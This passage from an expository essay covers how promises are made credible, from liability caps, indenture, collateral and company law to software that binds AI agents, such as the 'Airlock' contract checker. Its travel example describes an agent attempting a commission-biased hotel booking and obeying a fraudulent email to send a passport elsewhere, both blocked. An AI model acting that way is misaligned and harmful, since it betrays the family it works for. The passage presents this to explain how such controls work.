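Because the laws applied only to new marriages, Koudijs and Salisbury could compare couples in the same state who had married shortly before and shortly after the change. States passed the laws at different times, which let them account for how long each couple had been married. They matched marriage records to the censuses of 1840 and 1850. To estimate what each spouse had brought to the marriage, they used the average number of enslaved people held in 1840 by people with the same surname in the same state. They measured a couple's investment in 1850 by their land and the people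 they enslaved, the two main forms of wealth in the plantation economy.

Couples who married under the new laws invested more than earlier couples when most of the property came from the husband, and less when most came from the wife. The published version, *Limited liability and investment*, reports the same pattern.

Suppose a couple has $10,000, of which $1,000 came from the wife. After the change, creditors can still reach $9,000, so they have little reason to lend less. The couple knows it will keep $1,000 whatever happens, and may be more willing to take a risk. If $9,000 came from the wife, the family is much safer, but creditors can reach only $1,000. The family may want to borrow more than ever but find nobody willing to lend.

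Koudijs and Salisbury could not observe the loans themselves, so they inferred the role of credit from what couples owned. The laws might also have changed who married whom. In earlier work, they had found that rich women became more likely to marry poorer men, so they adjusted for each spouse's family wealth. They also checked whether parents had started leaving less to daughters, which could have explained the fall in investment, but parents had left them more.

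Families who are better protected from creditors may also take more risks at other people's expense. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a later study of similar laws in New England, compared banks whose managers had married before the change with banks whose managers had married after it. Banks run by the better-protected managers borrowed more relative to their own capital and more often renewed loans that should have been written off. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–1878. The effect was strongest where the manager's wife came from a rich family. The study found no sign of an offsetting rise in investment by firms in the surrounding counties.

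### Promises to work

Migrants to colonial America could finance their voyage by pledging their future labour, which the law no longer lets people do. In the seventeenth century, the passage from England cost about £5 or £6, which few young workers had, and a lender in London could hardly expect to collect from a borrower across the Atlantic. David Galenson's *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* (1984) explains how indenture solved this problem. A migrant signed a contract to work for a fixed number of years, usually at least four. A merchant or ship's captain paid for the voyage and sold the contract to a colonial employer on arrival. Between half and two-thirds of white migrants to the American colonies from the 1630s to the Revolution came this way.

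The length of the contract depended on the value of the migrant's work and the conditions at the destination. Migrants whose work was worth more, such as those who had a trade or could write, repaid the fare sooner and so could get shorter terms. Those who agreed to go to the West Indies, where conditions were worse, also served shorter terms. This suggests that competition gave migrants some of the value of their promise. But once ashore, they could not leave a bad master for a better one, and colonial courts could extend the service of those who ran away. Galenson attributes the system's later decline among Europeans largely to cheaper passages and rising incomes, which let more people pay their own fare.

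Until 1875, British workers could go to prison for leaving a job early. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, found that employers prosecuted more workers when high prices for textiles, iron and coal made labour scarce, which is when workers had most to gain by moving. After Parliament abolished the penalty, wages rose more in the counties that had prosecuted more workers. Wages also began to follow the ups and downs of local industry more closely.

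Naidu and Yuchtman think the threat of prison had let workers trade high wages in good years for steadier pay. Suppose the going wage is 30 shillings a week in a boom and 20 in a slump, with booms half the time. An employer might offer a steady 24 shillings, losing 4 in a slump and gaining 6 in a boom. A worker who fears the slump may like this, even though the average wage elsewhere is 25. But in the next boom the worker could earn 6 shillings more by leaving. If nothing stops workers from leaving, the employer overpays in slumps and loses its staff in booms, so it will not make the offer. Without the threat of prison, average pay therefore rises to 25 shillings but becomes less stable.

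On this account, Holmes was partly right in his dissent in Alonzo Bailey's case. Workers who could no longer bind themselves lost one thing employers had offered in return, a steady wage. But overall pay did not fall, even though his argument might suggest that it would. Whether workers were better off depends on how much they valued stability and whether they had freely chosen the old terms. A miner in a town where every employer used the same contracts had little choice, and wages may have risen after 1875 partly because employers had been underpaying workers who could not leave.

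In *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) reproduced the original tables and then varied the methods. The link between booms and prosecutions held up in half of their checks. It was weaker when they compared these prosecutions with prosecutions for other offences, or allowed for events that affected a whole region in a particular year. The checks concern when employers prosecuted, and do not show how much wages rose because the penalty was removed.

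### Who gains from being bound more tightly

There is fairly good evidence that stronger liability lowers the price of credit, because the 2005 reform affected some borrowers far more than others and interest rates moved when expected. The evidence on access to credit is more mixed. Small firms seem to lose some loans when exemptions rise, but the large effect on poor households in 1983 may have had other causes. Stronger liability is most useful to people who are confident they can keep a promise and need to convince a stranger. People at serious risk of illness or unemployment benefit least and may reasonably prefer to pay more for credit and keep their protection.

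These findings are hard to apply to AI agents, partly because most of the studies concern laws that covered everyone in a state. A Texan with an unlimited exemption competes for loans mainly with other Texans who have the same exemption, while someone bidding against an AI agent might face a rival with much more backing its promises. The southern marriages are the closest comparison, because couples with different liability lived in the same state and could approach the same lenders. Couples whose property was mostly protected ended up with less land and other wealth, but the study does not show whether other couples took the opportunities they missed.

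Loans are also an extreme case, because a lender hands over the whole sum upfront and may wait years to get it back. A seller whose buyer pays on delivery has little reason to care about exemptions, so the effect of a liability cap on credit card rates is weak evidence of its effect on the price of a used car or a week's freelance work.

Large companies that use AI agents may also want less protection than homeowners do. The homeowners who borrowed more when exemptions rose were protecting a home they could not easily replace. A large company that uses AI agents for thousands of small deals can absorb a loss on one of them, so it gives up less by accepting full liability on each. It may therefore be able to make stronger promises than a person could. None of these studies measures this difference in the demand for protection.

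One drawback of being bound to an agreement also applies to AI agents. A British worker who could not leave a job during a boom had to turn down a better wage, and a company whose AI agent cannot withdraw from an agreed deal will sometimes have to turn down a better offer.

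## Collateral, guarantors and companies as ways round a liability cap

Many people can borrow $300,000 to buy a house because the lender can take the house even if they go bankrupt. Few could borrow that much on their signature alone, since a bankruptcy court might cancel the debt. A person can also get round a liability cap by handing over money in advance, having someone else guarantee the promise, or making the promise through a company. A promise is believable when p × min(D, W) + R ≥ g. Most of these methods increase the left side, which is what the promiser stands to lose, while splitting a deal into stages reduces g, the gain from breaking the promise.

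### Collateral

Collateral is property that a lender may take and sell if the borrower does not repay. It adds to W, the reachable assets, and raises p, the chance of enforcement, because the lender knows where the property is and has first claim on it. The borrower risks losing something that may be worth more to them than its sale price.

People who own very little can sometimes pledge the thing they are buying. Jack, Kremer and colleagues (2023), in *Credit Access, Selection, and Incentives in a Market for Asset-Collateralized Loans*, tested this with a dairy cooperative in central Kenya. The cooperative offered nearly 2,000 farmers a loan for a 5,000-litre rainwater tank, which cost about $320, or a fifth of what a household consumed in a year. The loan and the interest rate were the same for everyone, but the researchers varied the security at random:

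| What secured the loan | Farmers who borrowed |
|---|---|
| Deposit for a third, guarantors for the rest | 2.4% |
| Deposit for 25%, the tank for 75% | 27.3% |
| Deposit for 4%, guarantors for 21%, the tank for 75% | 23.5% |
| Deposit for 4%, the tank for 96% | 44.3% |

The first row shows the cooperative's usual terms, which almost nobody was able or willing to meet. On the easiest terms, the cooperative repossessed one tank across 224 loans, and two across 205 when it later repeated the offer to other farmers. The proceeds covered the unpaid principal and interest. The researchers also returned most of the deposit to some borrowers after they took the loan, and released some guarantors. Repayment hardly changed, so the large deposits had kept out many farmers without doing much to make the others repay. The cooperative then cut its standard deposit to 20%.

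A water tank can serve as collateral because it is durable and a lender can find it beside the house. Someone borrowing for a nursing course has nothing comparable to pledge, because a lender cannot repossess training.

### Deposits and hostages

A promiser with cash can post a bond, which is money they lose if they break the promise. This raises p as well as W, because the other side doesn't have to find the money or win a case before the promiser parts with it. However, the promiser cannot use the money in the meantime. Oil companies in Texas may deposit cash with the Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator, as security for cleaning up their wells, but the interest goes to a state cleanup fund. If a company could otherwise earn 5%, a $50,000 deposit costs it $2,500 a year. People without savings, who most need a way to reassure others, cannot post a cash bond.

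Economists use "hostage" for anything of value that one side puts at risk to support a promise. The standard account is Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983), which he reworked in his book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In Williamson's model, a buyer places an order, the supplier makes an investment that is useless for anything else, and the buyer may then cancel.

Suppose a shop orders a lamp from a factory. The factory first spends $15 on special tooling and later $20 on making the lamp. Before delivery, the shop learns what customers will pay, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Competition between factories keeps the price at the level where the factory just breaks even on average. The result depends on what the shop loses by cancelling:

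| If the shop cancels | Price of the lamp | Chance that the shop takes it | Shop's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses nothing | $50 | 50% | $12.50 |
| It loses something worth $15 to itself and nothing to the factory | $40 | 75% | $13.13 |
| It pays the factory $15 | $35 | 80% | $17.00 |

With free cancellation, the factory sells the lamp only half the time, so it must charge $30 above the cost of making it to recover the $15 spent on tooling. If the shop stakes $15 in cash, the price falls to $35. The shop will now take a lamp that it can sell for only $25, because losing $10 on the lamp is better than losing the $15 deposit. It cancels only if the lamp would sell for less than $20, the cost of making it. The shop therefore gains by offering the hostage, even though it sometimes loses the deposit.

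The factory may try to seize the $15. A factory that only pretended to buy the tooling would make a $15 profit if it could get the shop to cancel. It might withhold information or do the bare minimum that the contract requires until the shop gives up. Williamson notes that such conduct is hard to detect and prove, so a shop will offer less if it expects this.

One answer is to offer a hostage that the holder does not want. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. The middle row of the table shows the shop's equivalent. The factory has no reason to provoke a cancellation, but it also gets no compensation if the shop cancels, so it charges $40 instead of $35. Williamson therefore thinks such a hostage can help a supplier identify reliable buyers, but is a poor way to cover the supplier's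 losses.

The holder can also misjudge what a hostage is worth to the person who gave it. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells of John Marshal, a medieval English baron who gave his young son to King Stephen as security for a promise, then broke the promise. Marshal said he could make more sons, and the king could not bring himself to hang the boy.

Escrow deals with the danger of seizure by placing money, deeds or software code with a neutral third party, which releases them when agreed conditions are met. Williamson mentions a similar role for utility regulators, who can protect customers who pay an installation fee before they receive any service. The parties have to pay the third party and trust it, and it must be able to tell which of them broke the agreement. It is much easier to check whether a parcel arrived than to judge whether a designer did a good job.

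A hostage can also be part of the deal. A restaurant chain may require its franchisees, the independent owners who run its branches, to rent their premises from the chain on short leases. A franchisee who serves bad food can then lose the site and much of the money spent on fitting it out. But the chain could also threaten an honest franchisee with eviction to get better terms. Williamson suggests that each side have specialised assets at risk, so that both lose if the relationship ends.

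### Using someone else's wealth

A guarantor promises to pay if the borrower does not. The lender can then collect from the guarantor's assets as well as the borrower's, but the guarantee gives the borrower no reason to repay unless they care about the guarantor or would have to reimburse them. Guarantors usually take on this risk as a favour, so people whose friends and relatives are poor may not find a suitable one.

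In group lending, if one member defaults, the others have to pay, so borrowers have a reason to choose partners carefully and put pressure on anyone who falls behind. This adds to R, the promiser's losses outside court. It also makes careful borrowers pay for careless ones, and people whose neighbours distrust them may not find a group. In the Kenyan experiment, Jack and colleagues found no evidence that replacing most of the deposit with guarantors changed how many farmers borrowed or how well they repaid. The experiment tested only guarantors for individual loans, which are one form of shared liability.

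A builder can buy a surety bond, in which a specialised company promises the customer that it will pay or arrange for someone to finish the work if the builder fails. The builder pays a premium and does not have to deposit the full sum. According to NASBP (2024), a trade association for the industry, the US government has required bonds on federal contracts since 1894, and the current threshold for construction is $150,000. NASBP puts the usual premium at 0.5% to 3% of the contract price, or $2,500 to $15,000 on a $500,000 job. The National Academies give a range of 0.5% to 2% and note that the builder passes this cost on to the customer.

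The surety's money protects the customer, but it does not by itself stop the contractor from abandoning the job. The contractor with only $30,000, who could gain $40,000 by leaving, would still come out ahead on average, however rich the surety is. The surety can give him another reason to finish by refusing to back his future jobs if he leaves, which would shut him out of most public construction.

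Sureties also screen builders. An industry brochure, *The Importance of Surety Bonds In Construction*, says that a surety may require a personal or corporate indemnity, a promise to repay whatever the surety pays out. A builder with little money or experience may therefore fail to get a bond. The SBA, the US government's small business agency, guarantees bonds for small firms that might not meet a surety's normal criteria, so the government backs the surety, which in turn backs the builder.

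### Insurance and its gatekeepers

Liability insurance pays the compensation that the insured person owes for harm, but usually not for harm they cause on purpose. It is most useful for honest failures, such as a fire at a customer's house, because it covers losses greater than the promiser's own wealth. In Shavell's model, it keeps people careful only if the insurer can observe their precautions.

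*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a 2001 Texas rule that made oil and gas companies buy cover for environmental damage they might be unable to pay for. Insurers set premiums partly according to a company's safety record. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, small companies broke water protection rules less often in the two years after the rule than in the two years before, while large companies, which could already pay for damage, hardly changed.

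Some of this improvement came from better practices, but many small companies also cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. Boomhower found that larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. The insurers had in effect decided who could stay in business. Insurance Journal's *Well-Control Coverage Drying Up for Small, Independents in Oil Patch* (2001) reported that small drilling contractors were also having growing trouble getting insurance against losing control of a well.

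### Smaller steps and reputation

The contractor with $30,000 needs more assets because he could gain $40,000 by leaving. If the customer divides the job into four stages and pays for each after an inspection, he might gain only $10,000 by leaving at any one point. With an 0.8 chance of enforcement, $12,500 in reachable assets would be enough to keep him at work, so he would not need a guarantor or a bond.

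Staging takes time and requires extra inspections, and somebody has to pay for materials before the next instalment arrives. A contractor with no savings may be unable to wait for payment, so the customer has to pay earlier and take more of the risk. Some promises are also hard to divide. For example, a buyer who needs the whole price of a house on one day can't borrow it in small steps.

Reputation raises R and needs no court. Williamson discusses agreements in which the only penalty for cheating is that the other side stops dealing. A caterer who earns $20,000 a year from a regular client has good reason not to cheat that client over a $2,000 wedding. But trust takes time to earn, so newcomers have little reputation to lose. Reputation also protects the client less when the caterer is about to retire, a situation that resembles the last round of Bohnet and colleagues' experiment.

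### How a company makes its promises believable

Companies make most of the largest promises in business, although their owners usually have limited liability, which means they can lose at most what they put into the company. If a company's breach of contract costs a customer $10 million, the customer normally cannot take the shareholders' homes or savings. This looks like a severe liability cap, and it should make companies hard to trust.

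Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, explain why people trust companies anyway. A firm needs managers who can sign contracts for it and a pool of assets from which others can collect if it breaks those contracts. They call this pool the firm's "bonding assets" and argue that the most important thing company law does is protect it from the owners' personal creditors. Ricks (2016), in *Organizational Law As Commitment Device*, calls this general approach the dominant view in the field.

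Suppose two sisters each own half of a bakery with $100,000 in assets. The bakery owes its flour supplier $60,000, and one sister personally owes a bank $80,000 that she cannot pay. If the bank could take her half of the bakery's assets, only $50,000 would be left for the supplier. If the bakery is a company, the supplier has first claim and gets the full $60,000. The bank can then get at most $20,000, which is the indebted sister's half of the remaining $40,000.

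Hansmann and Kraakman call this affirmative asset partitioning. The bank also cannot make the company sell its ovens to pay the sister's debt. It can take her shares, but a shareholder usually needs majority support to force a sale of the company's assets. This matters because a working bakery may be worth far more than its ovens would fetch at auction.

Without this protection, the flour supplier would have to investigate both sisters as well as the bakery. If one of them also owned part of a hotel, the supplier would have to check the hotel's finances too, because the hotel's creditors might try to claim her share of the bakery. Checking every shareholder of a large company whose shares change hands daily would be far too expensive. Lenders would charge more to cover the uncertainty, or refuse to lend.

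The same reasoning explains why one business may split into several companies. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a group that runs hotels and oil fields. A linen supplier can judge the hotels but knows little about oil. If the hotels are a separate company, the supplier can give them credit without worrying that losses on oil will leave it unpaid. The group has the same total assets, but may be able to borrow more cheaply. But each smaller company is more likely to go bankrupt than the whole group, and the parent may be tempted to move money out of a failing one.

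Limited liability provides the opposite protection, keeping the owners' personal assets from the company's creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman treat it as useful but secondary. It makes shares easier to trade, because buyers don't need to worry about how rich the other shareholders are, and it avoids the cost of suing thousands of people for small amounts. But companies can exist without it. In California from 1849 to 1931, a shareholder with 5% of a company was liable for 5% of its unpaid debts, however large. Hansmann and Kraakman think others may have exaggerated the difficulty of collecting from shareholders, since nineteenth-century creditors had workable procedures for it.

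Hansmann and Kraakman think reputation and the threat of criminal penalties are poor substitutes for a pool of assets, especially when a company has many owners who keep changing. A shareholder who plans to sell next week has little reason to care how customers will regard the company in five years.

### When the company is an empty shell

A protected pool of assets helps creditors only if there is something in it. Owners with limited liability may take money out of a company or gamble with what is left, since creditors bear much of the loss if the company fails. Courts can reverse some of these transfers and sometimes hold owners personally liable, but Hansmann and Kraakman note that these remedies are imperfect and costly.

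Unlike a person, a company cannot get a discharge under Chapter 7. In *In re Charles Enterprises*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of West Virginia explains that Congress made this rule to stop people from trading in "corporate shells", companies with no real business left. Bloomberg Law's *The Toolbox* says a company can still get a discharge under Chapter 11, the usual procedure for reorganising a business, but not if it sells nearly everything and closes.

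A company gets no discharge under Chapter 7, so a failed company's liability legally lasts longer than a bankrupt person's, but creditors may gain nothing from this. A bankrupt nurse can go on earning, so a creditor has reason to keep the claim alive, whereas a company that has sold its assets and dismissed its staff has no future income. In *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Case as Bad Faith Filing*, the bankruptcy judge Paskay called it unusual for companies to file under Chapter 7, because they get no discharge and any assets they once had are "soon long gone".

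Selling an old oil well to a small company can be a way to avoid paying to seal it. An owner must eventually seal a well to stop it from leaking, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. A large company can pay, but a small buyer may go bankrupt first. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed within five years if they had changed hands. The gap was especially large for wells that went to small companies.

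Not every such sale is an attempt to escape a debt. A small company with lower costs may be able to keep an old well profitable for longer, and the study found that wells sold to small companies were more likely to stay in production. But the people living near a well have no say in who buys it.

### Personal guarantees

Lenders to small companies often ask the owner to guarantee the loan. In Fed Small Business' *2026 Report on Employer Firms*, a survey by the Federal Reserve Banks, 59% of the small firms with debt had used a personal guarantee to secure it, and 51% had used business assets. The 6,525 firms that responded were not a random sample, so these figures are only a rough guide to small firms in general.

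The guarantee removes the owner's limited liability for that loan. It gives the lender more assets to collect from and discourages the owner from emptying the company's bank account before the company fails. Other creditors cannot claim under it, so a customer who has paid a deposit for a kitchen must still rely on the company's assets unless they get a guarantee too.

The owner's guarantee is also subject once more to the legal limits on what a person can pledge. If the company fails, the owner can usually discharge the guarantee in bankruptcy, so a guarantee from an owner with few assets beyond the company adds little to the company's promise.

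### A known fund against unlimited liability

Suppose a customer who could lose $100,000 is choosing between two builders. One is a company with $100,000 that the customer can verify and that no other creditor can take. The other works in his own name and accepts unlimited liability, but as far as the customer can tell, he is equally likely to have nothing or $400,000. That averages $200,000, twice what the company has.

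With a 0.8 chance of enforcement, the customer can expect to collect $80,000 of the $100,000 award from the company after a failure. From the individual, the customer can expect the same amount if he is rich and nothing if he is poor, or $40,000 on average. If each builder could gain $40,000 by cheating, liability would deter the company, but it would deter the individual only if he were rich.

The company's advantage depends on the size of its fund. If the fund held less than $50,000, the customer would get less compensation on average from the company than from the individual. The individual would also be the better choice on average if the customer could lose $400,000, because the company could still pay only $100,000.

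## How AI agents can bind themselves through software

A customer who has verified a builder's fund knows what the builder could pay, but not whether it will do the work. When the other side is software, the customer may also be able to check in advance that it cannot break an agreed term. A technical arrangement that lets a counterparty do this is called verifiable binding. For example, if a purchasing agent cannot spend more than €2,000, nobody has to consider what it would gain by overspending.

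Telling an agent to stay within €2,000 does not ensure that it will. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that an agent may make mistakes or follow a malicious web page instead of its instructions. Training makes an agent more likely to obey but does not guarantee it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare training an agent to teaching people to drive, and systems outside the agent to traffic lights and roundabouts. They class devices that enforce commitments as outside systems.

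### Two programs that read each other

The mathematical work on this subject began with agents that inspect each other directly. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who each submit a computer program to play a game for them. Each program can read the other's code before choosing what to do. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's goods game without a court. Each side gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The players meet only once, so neither has a reputation to protect.

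Suppose the buyer and the seller both hand in this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, do my part of the deal. Otherwise, do not." The texts match, so the seller delivers, the buyer pays and each gets 3. A buyer who hopes to get 5 by taking the goods without paying has to hand in a different program. The texts then differ, so the seller's program keeps the goods and the buyer gets 1. The seller faces the same choice, so neither gains by switching programs alone. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium.

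The players do not need a court, because each has fixed its response to cheating before the other can cheat. But Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be able to carry out the actions they select. If the seller's program selects delivery, someone still has to ship the goods.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least what they could get if the other tried to punish them, which is 1 in the goods game. For example, the buyer could always pay while the seller delivers only half the time, which gives the seller 4 on average and the buyer 1.5. The buyer would get only 1 by rejecting this arrangement, so binding software can make a very uneven bargain stable as well as a fair one.

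The matching program is older than the term. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to several authors, the earliest writing in 1984. Its weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two traders who bought their software from different firms would never make a deal. Even adding a comment to the code, which doesn't change how it runs, makes the other program cheat, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

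*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a mathematical proof. Its program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It cannot prove this about a program that always cheats, so no program can exploit it.

When two programs each cooperate only if they can prove that the other will, neither seems able to cooperate until the other does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains how Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. According to the theorem, anyone who can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and the statement would be true. This reasoning proves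 the "if" sentence that the theorem requires, so the statement is provable, and the programs find the proof and cooperate.

Real programs cannot search for a proof forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that looks only for proofs up to a certain length. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

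### Why this does not carry over to large neural networks

These results depend on code whose behaviour a reader can work out. The AI model inside a modern agent is a neural network, which is mostly a very long list of numbers set during training. Lin and colleagues write that feeding one network's numbers into another would take too much computation, and that the numbers have no clear meaning to the recipient. Even for ordinary code, no general method can determine how every possible program will behave (Rice's theorem), although proofs about particular simple programs are often possible.

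Two companies could check that their agents run on identical models, but this would not reproduce Tennenholtz's result. The matching program cooperates with its copy only because a line of its code makes it do so, and a neural network has no such line to inspect. Each agent also follows its own principal's instructions, so two copies of one model may behave differently in the same negotiation.

Lin and colleagues propose having a language model write the agent's strategy as a short, readable program. The other side's language model reads this program and writes a response. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a simulated task where agents gather food together. But a language model can misread code, so the other side gets a good guess about the agent's behaviour rather than a guarantee. The other side must also know that the agent will run the code it has shown.

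Duclaux and colleagues call full access to the other side's code a strong assumption, since outsiders can often only question a model and see its answers. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that no one had yet found a practical use for agents that read each other's code.

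### Controlling what the agent can do

Other devices, such as smart contracts, control an agent's actions from outside, without anyone having to inspect the agent itself. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, which is a shared record of transactions maintained by many computers. The program can hold money and pay it out under rules the parties fixed in advance. A buyer in the goods game could deposit the price of 3 in a smart contract that pays the seller on delivery. The seller can then deliver safely, because the buyer cannot take the money back.

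Escrow on a blockchain works like ordinary escrow, with a program in place of the third party. But the program controls only what happens on the blockchain and cannot detect whether a crate has arrived at a warehouse. It relies on an outside source, called an oracle, to report the delivery. The parties can verify who sent the report, but they still have to trust that it is accurate.

Remote attestation proves which software is running on someone else's computer. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes the hardware required. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change it. The processor can then issue a cryptographic certificate identifying the program, so the other party can check that it matches the code they agreed to.

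Attestation therefore guards against an agent that shows one program and runs another, but it does not establish what the program will do. A certificate for a neural network identifies the model but does not show whether it will keep a promise. The hardware is also imperfect. Schlegel and Sun cite attacks that extract secrets by observing a computation's timing or pattern of memory use.

A more promising use of attestation is to certify a small, readable program that stands between the agent and everything it could damage, so that no one has to understand the agent itself.

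### A travel contract that the agent cannot break

Ciliberto and colleagues designed such a program, which they call the Airlock. The agent runs inside it and can act only by sending it requests. Each request must come with a mathematical proof that the action will comply with the contract, however the outside world responds. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, just as a completed puzzle is easier to check than to solve.

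In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract sets these terms:

- The agent can commit at most €2,000 to the trip, including fees.
- It can book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model that both sides chose at signing gives the ratings.
- It can send the passport only to a named consulate.
- The Airlock holds a further €300 of the family's money, in effect the agency's fee. The agency gets it once all three nights have confirmed bookings and the consulate has granted the visa.
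- If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the €300 goes back to the family.

The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for €260, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the request. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then finds the Hotel Aurora, which scores 8, and books the first night there for €900, leaving €1,100 for the other two nights.

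Later the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries, but the Airlock blocks it because the address is not the consulate's. The agent also tries to claim the €300 while the visa is still pending, and the claim fails. Once the consulate has granted the visa, the claim succeeds, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. The Airlock has stopped the biased booking and the theft of the passport without having to detect the commission or the fraud.

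Ciliberto and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, the contract's terms hold from its start until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The agency can receive the €300 only if the hotels and visa are in place. If the contract has a deadline, either payment or termination begins by then.

They did not prove that the agent will succeed. It may fail to find a suitable hotel, or a proof for a good booking. The Airlock can stop the agent from acting but cannot make it act, and the injunction against Johanna Wagner had the same limit.

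The guarantee also depends on several assumptions that the parties have to trust. For each one, the table gives an example of how the travel contract could go wrong if that assumption were false.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only correct proofs | The agent books the Belvedere with a faulty proof |
| The Airlock runs the agreed software | Its operator pays the agency before the visa arrives |
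| The contract's description of outside services is accurate | A hotel adds an unexpected charge and the family pays more than €2,000 |
| The agent has no other way to act | It uses the family's card details to book outside the contract |
| The terms express what the family wants | The bookings meet every term but the trip is useless |

The parties can check the first two in advance. They check the second by remote attestation, which requires trusting the processor's maker. The third depends partly on hotels and payment companies that may not have signed anything. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record, before signing, who will be responsible for each remaining assumption. The word "verifiably" therefore fits the Airlock's own checks but is too strong for the whole chain from a request to a hotel room.

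The system is also very new. Its designers have published working code but have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time and at a reasonable cost. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find that the means of establishing an unknown agent's identity and reputation on the open internet are largely immature. Payments have advanced further. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an AI agent to buy things through Mastercard, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. That does not by itself show what the agent has promised or whether it can break that promise.

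### Preventing a breach and paying for one

A court usually acts after a breach, whereas the Airlock acts before one. When a promise depends on a court, the promiser's reachable assets matter because the promiser could lose them by cheating. If software makes the breach impossible, that threat is unnecessary, so an agent with no money behind it can give the family the same assurance about the passport as one that belongs to a bank.

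Prevention is also better than compensation for harms that money cannot undo, such as a criminal getting a copy of the passport.

But the Airlock prevents only what the contract forbids. Suppose the agent spends the full €2,000 on non-refundable hotel rooms, and the consulate then refuses the visa. The agent stayed within the budget, and no term required it to wait for the visa. The family gets back its €300 but loses the €2,000. The agency put down no money of its own, so it loses only its fee.

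The family could ask the agency to deposit €2,000 as well, enough to cover the rooms, which the software would pay out if the consulate refused the visa. If the cancelled trip also cost the family €20,000 in lost business, the software could pay only the deposit, and they would have to find a person or company to sue for the rest. Similarly, if a roofer has only $5,000, putting it in a smart contract makes it easier to collect but does not make it enough to pay a $50,000 claim.

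So "without limit" suits a prohibition better than a payment. The ban on sending the passport elsewhere stays in force no matter how much a criminal offers the agency for it, but software can pay compensation only up to the funds it holds. Ciliberto and colleagues mention deposits and insurance as possible ways to cover losses, but leave their design for later work.

Badly written terms are another difficulty. In one of their examples, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but does not say that the dates must match. An agent could satisfy it with a flight in May and a room in June. A judge might look at what the parties evidently meant, but the Airlock would accept the bookings and release the fee. The hotel ratings have a similar weakness, because a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the AI model.

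Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI systems to draft the terms, explain them in plain language and look for absurd results the terms would allow. Standard contracts that experts have already reviewed would also help. These measures catch mistakes before signing, which matters because software that follows its terms exactly will carry out any mistakes in them.

### What people can do with the same devices

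People can already use many of these methods. In Tennenholtz's model, the players are programmers who choose which program to submit, so a person can take part in a program equilibrium by letting a program decide. Anyone with the money can deposit it in a smart contract. The family in the travel example benefits from a bound agent without understanding how it works, and could put its own assistant under the same budget.

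A human travel agent could also work through the Airlock, since the proof that the terms hold does not depend on who sends the requests. He could not spend more than the family's €2,000 or copy a passport he never sees. But the Airlock controls only what passes through it, so he could still telephone a friend about the family's travel plans. An AI agent, however, can run on a computer whose only connection to the outside world is the Airlock.

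The promise to forget is the clearest example of one that software can keep and a person cannot. Suppose an inventor wants to sell a secret manufacturing method. The buyer wants to see it before paying, but has no need to pay after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun propose sending an AI agent to examine the secret inside a trusted execution environment. If the two sides do not agree on a price, the system deletes what the agent has learned. A human expert could promise to forget the method but could not prove it. Software could also keep a hidden copy, so the promise depends on the hardware to prevent that.

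The human buyer can still benefit by hiring such an agent to look at the secret, so the advantage goes to whoever can afford to use the technology. Ciliberto and colleagues note that participation will depend on the cost of writing contracts and finding proofs, and on the terms that Airlock operators set.

### Commitments that serve a threat

Hammond and colleagues warn that the power to make believable commitments is "dual-use", because it helps people who make threats as well as those who want to cooperate. One of their examples is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many victims probably doubt that a criminal will unlock the files after taking the money. More victims might pay if the criminal could prove that payment would automatically release the key to the files. The family's €300 works in much the same way, since it passes to the agency once the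 agency has done its part.

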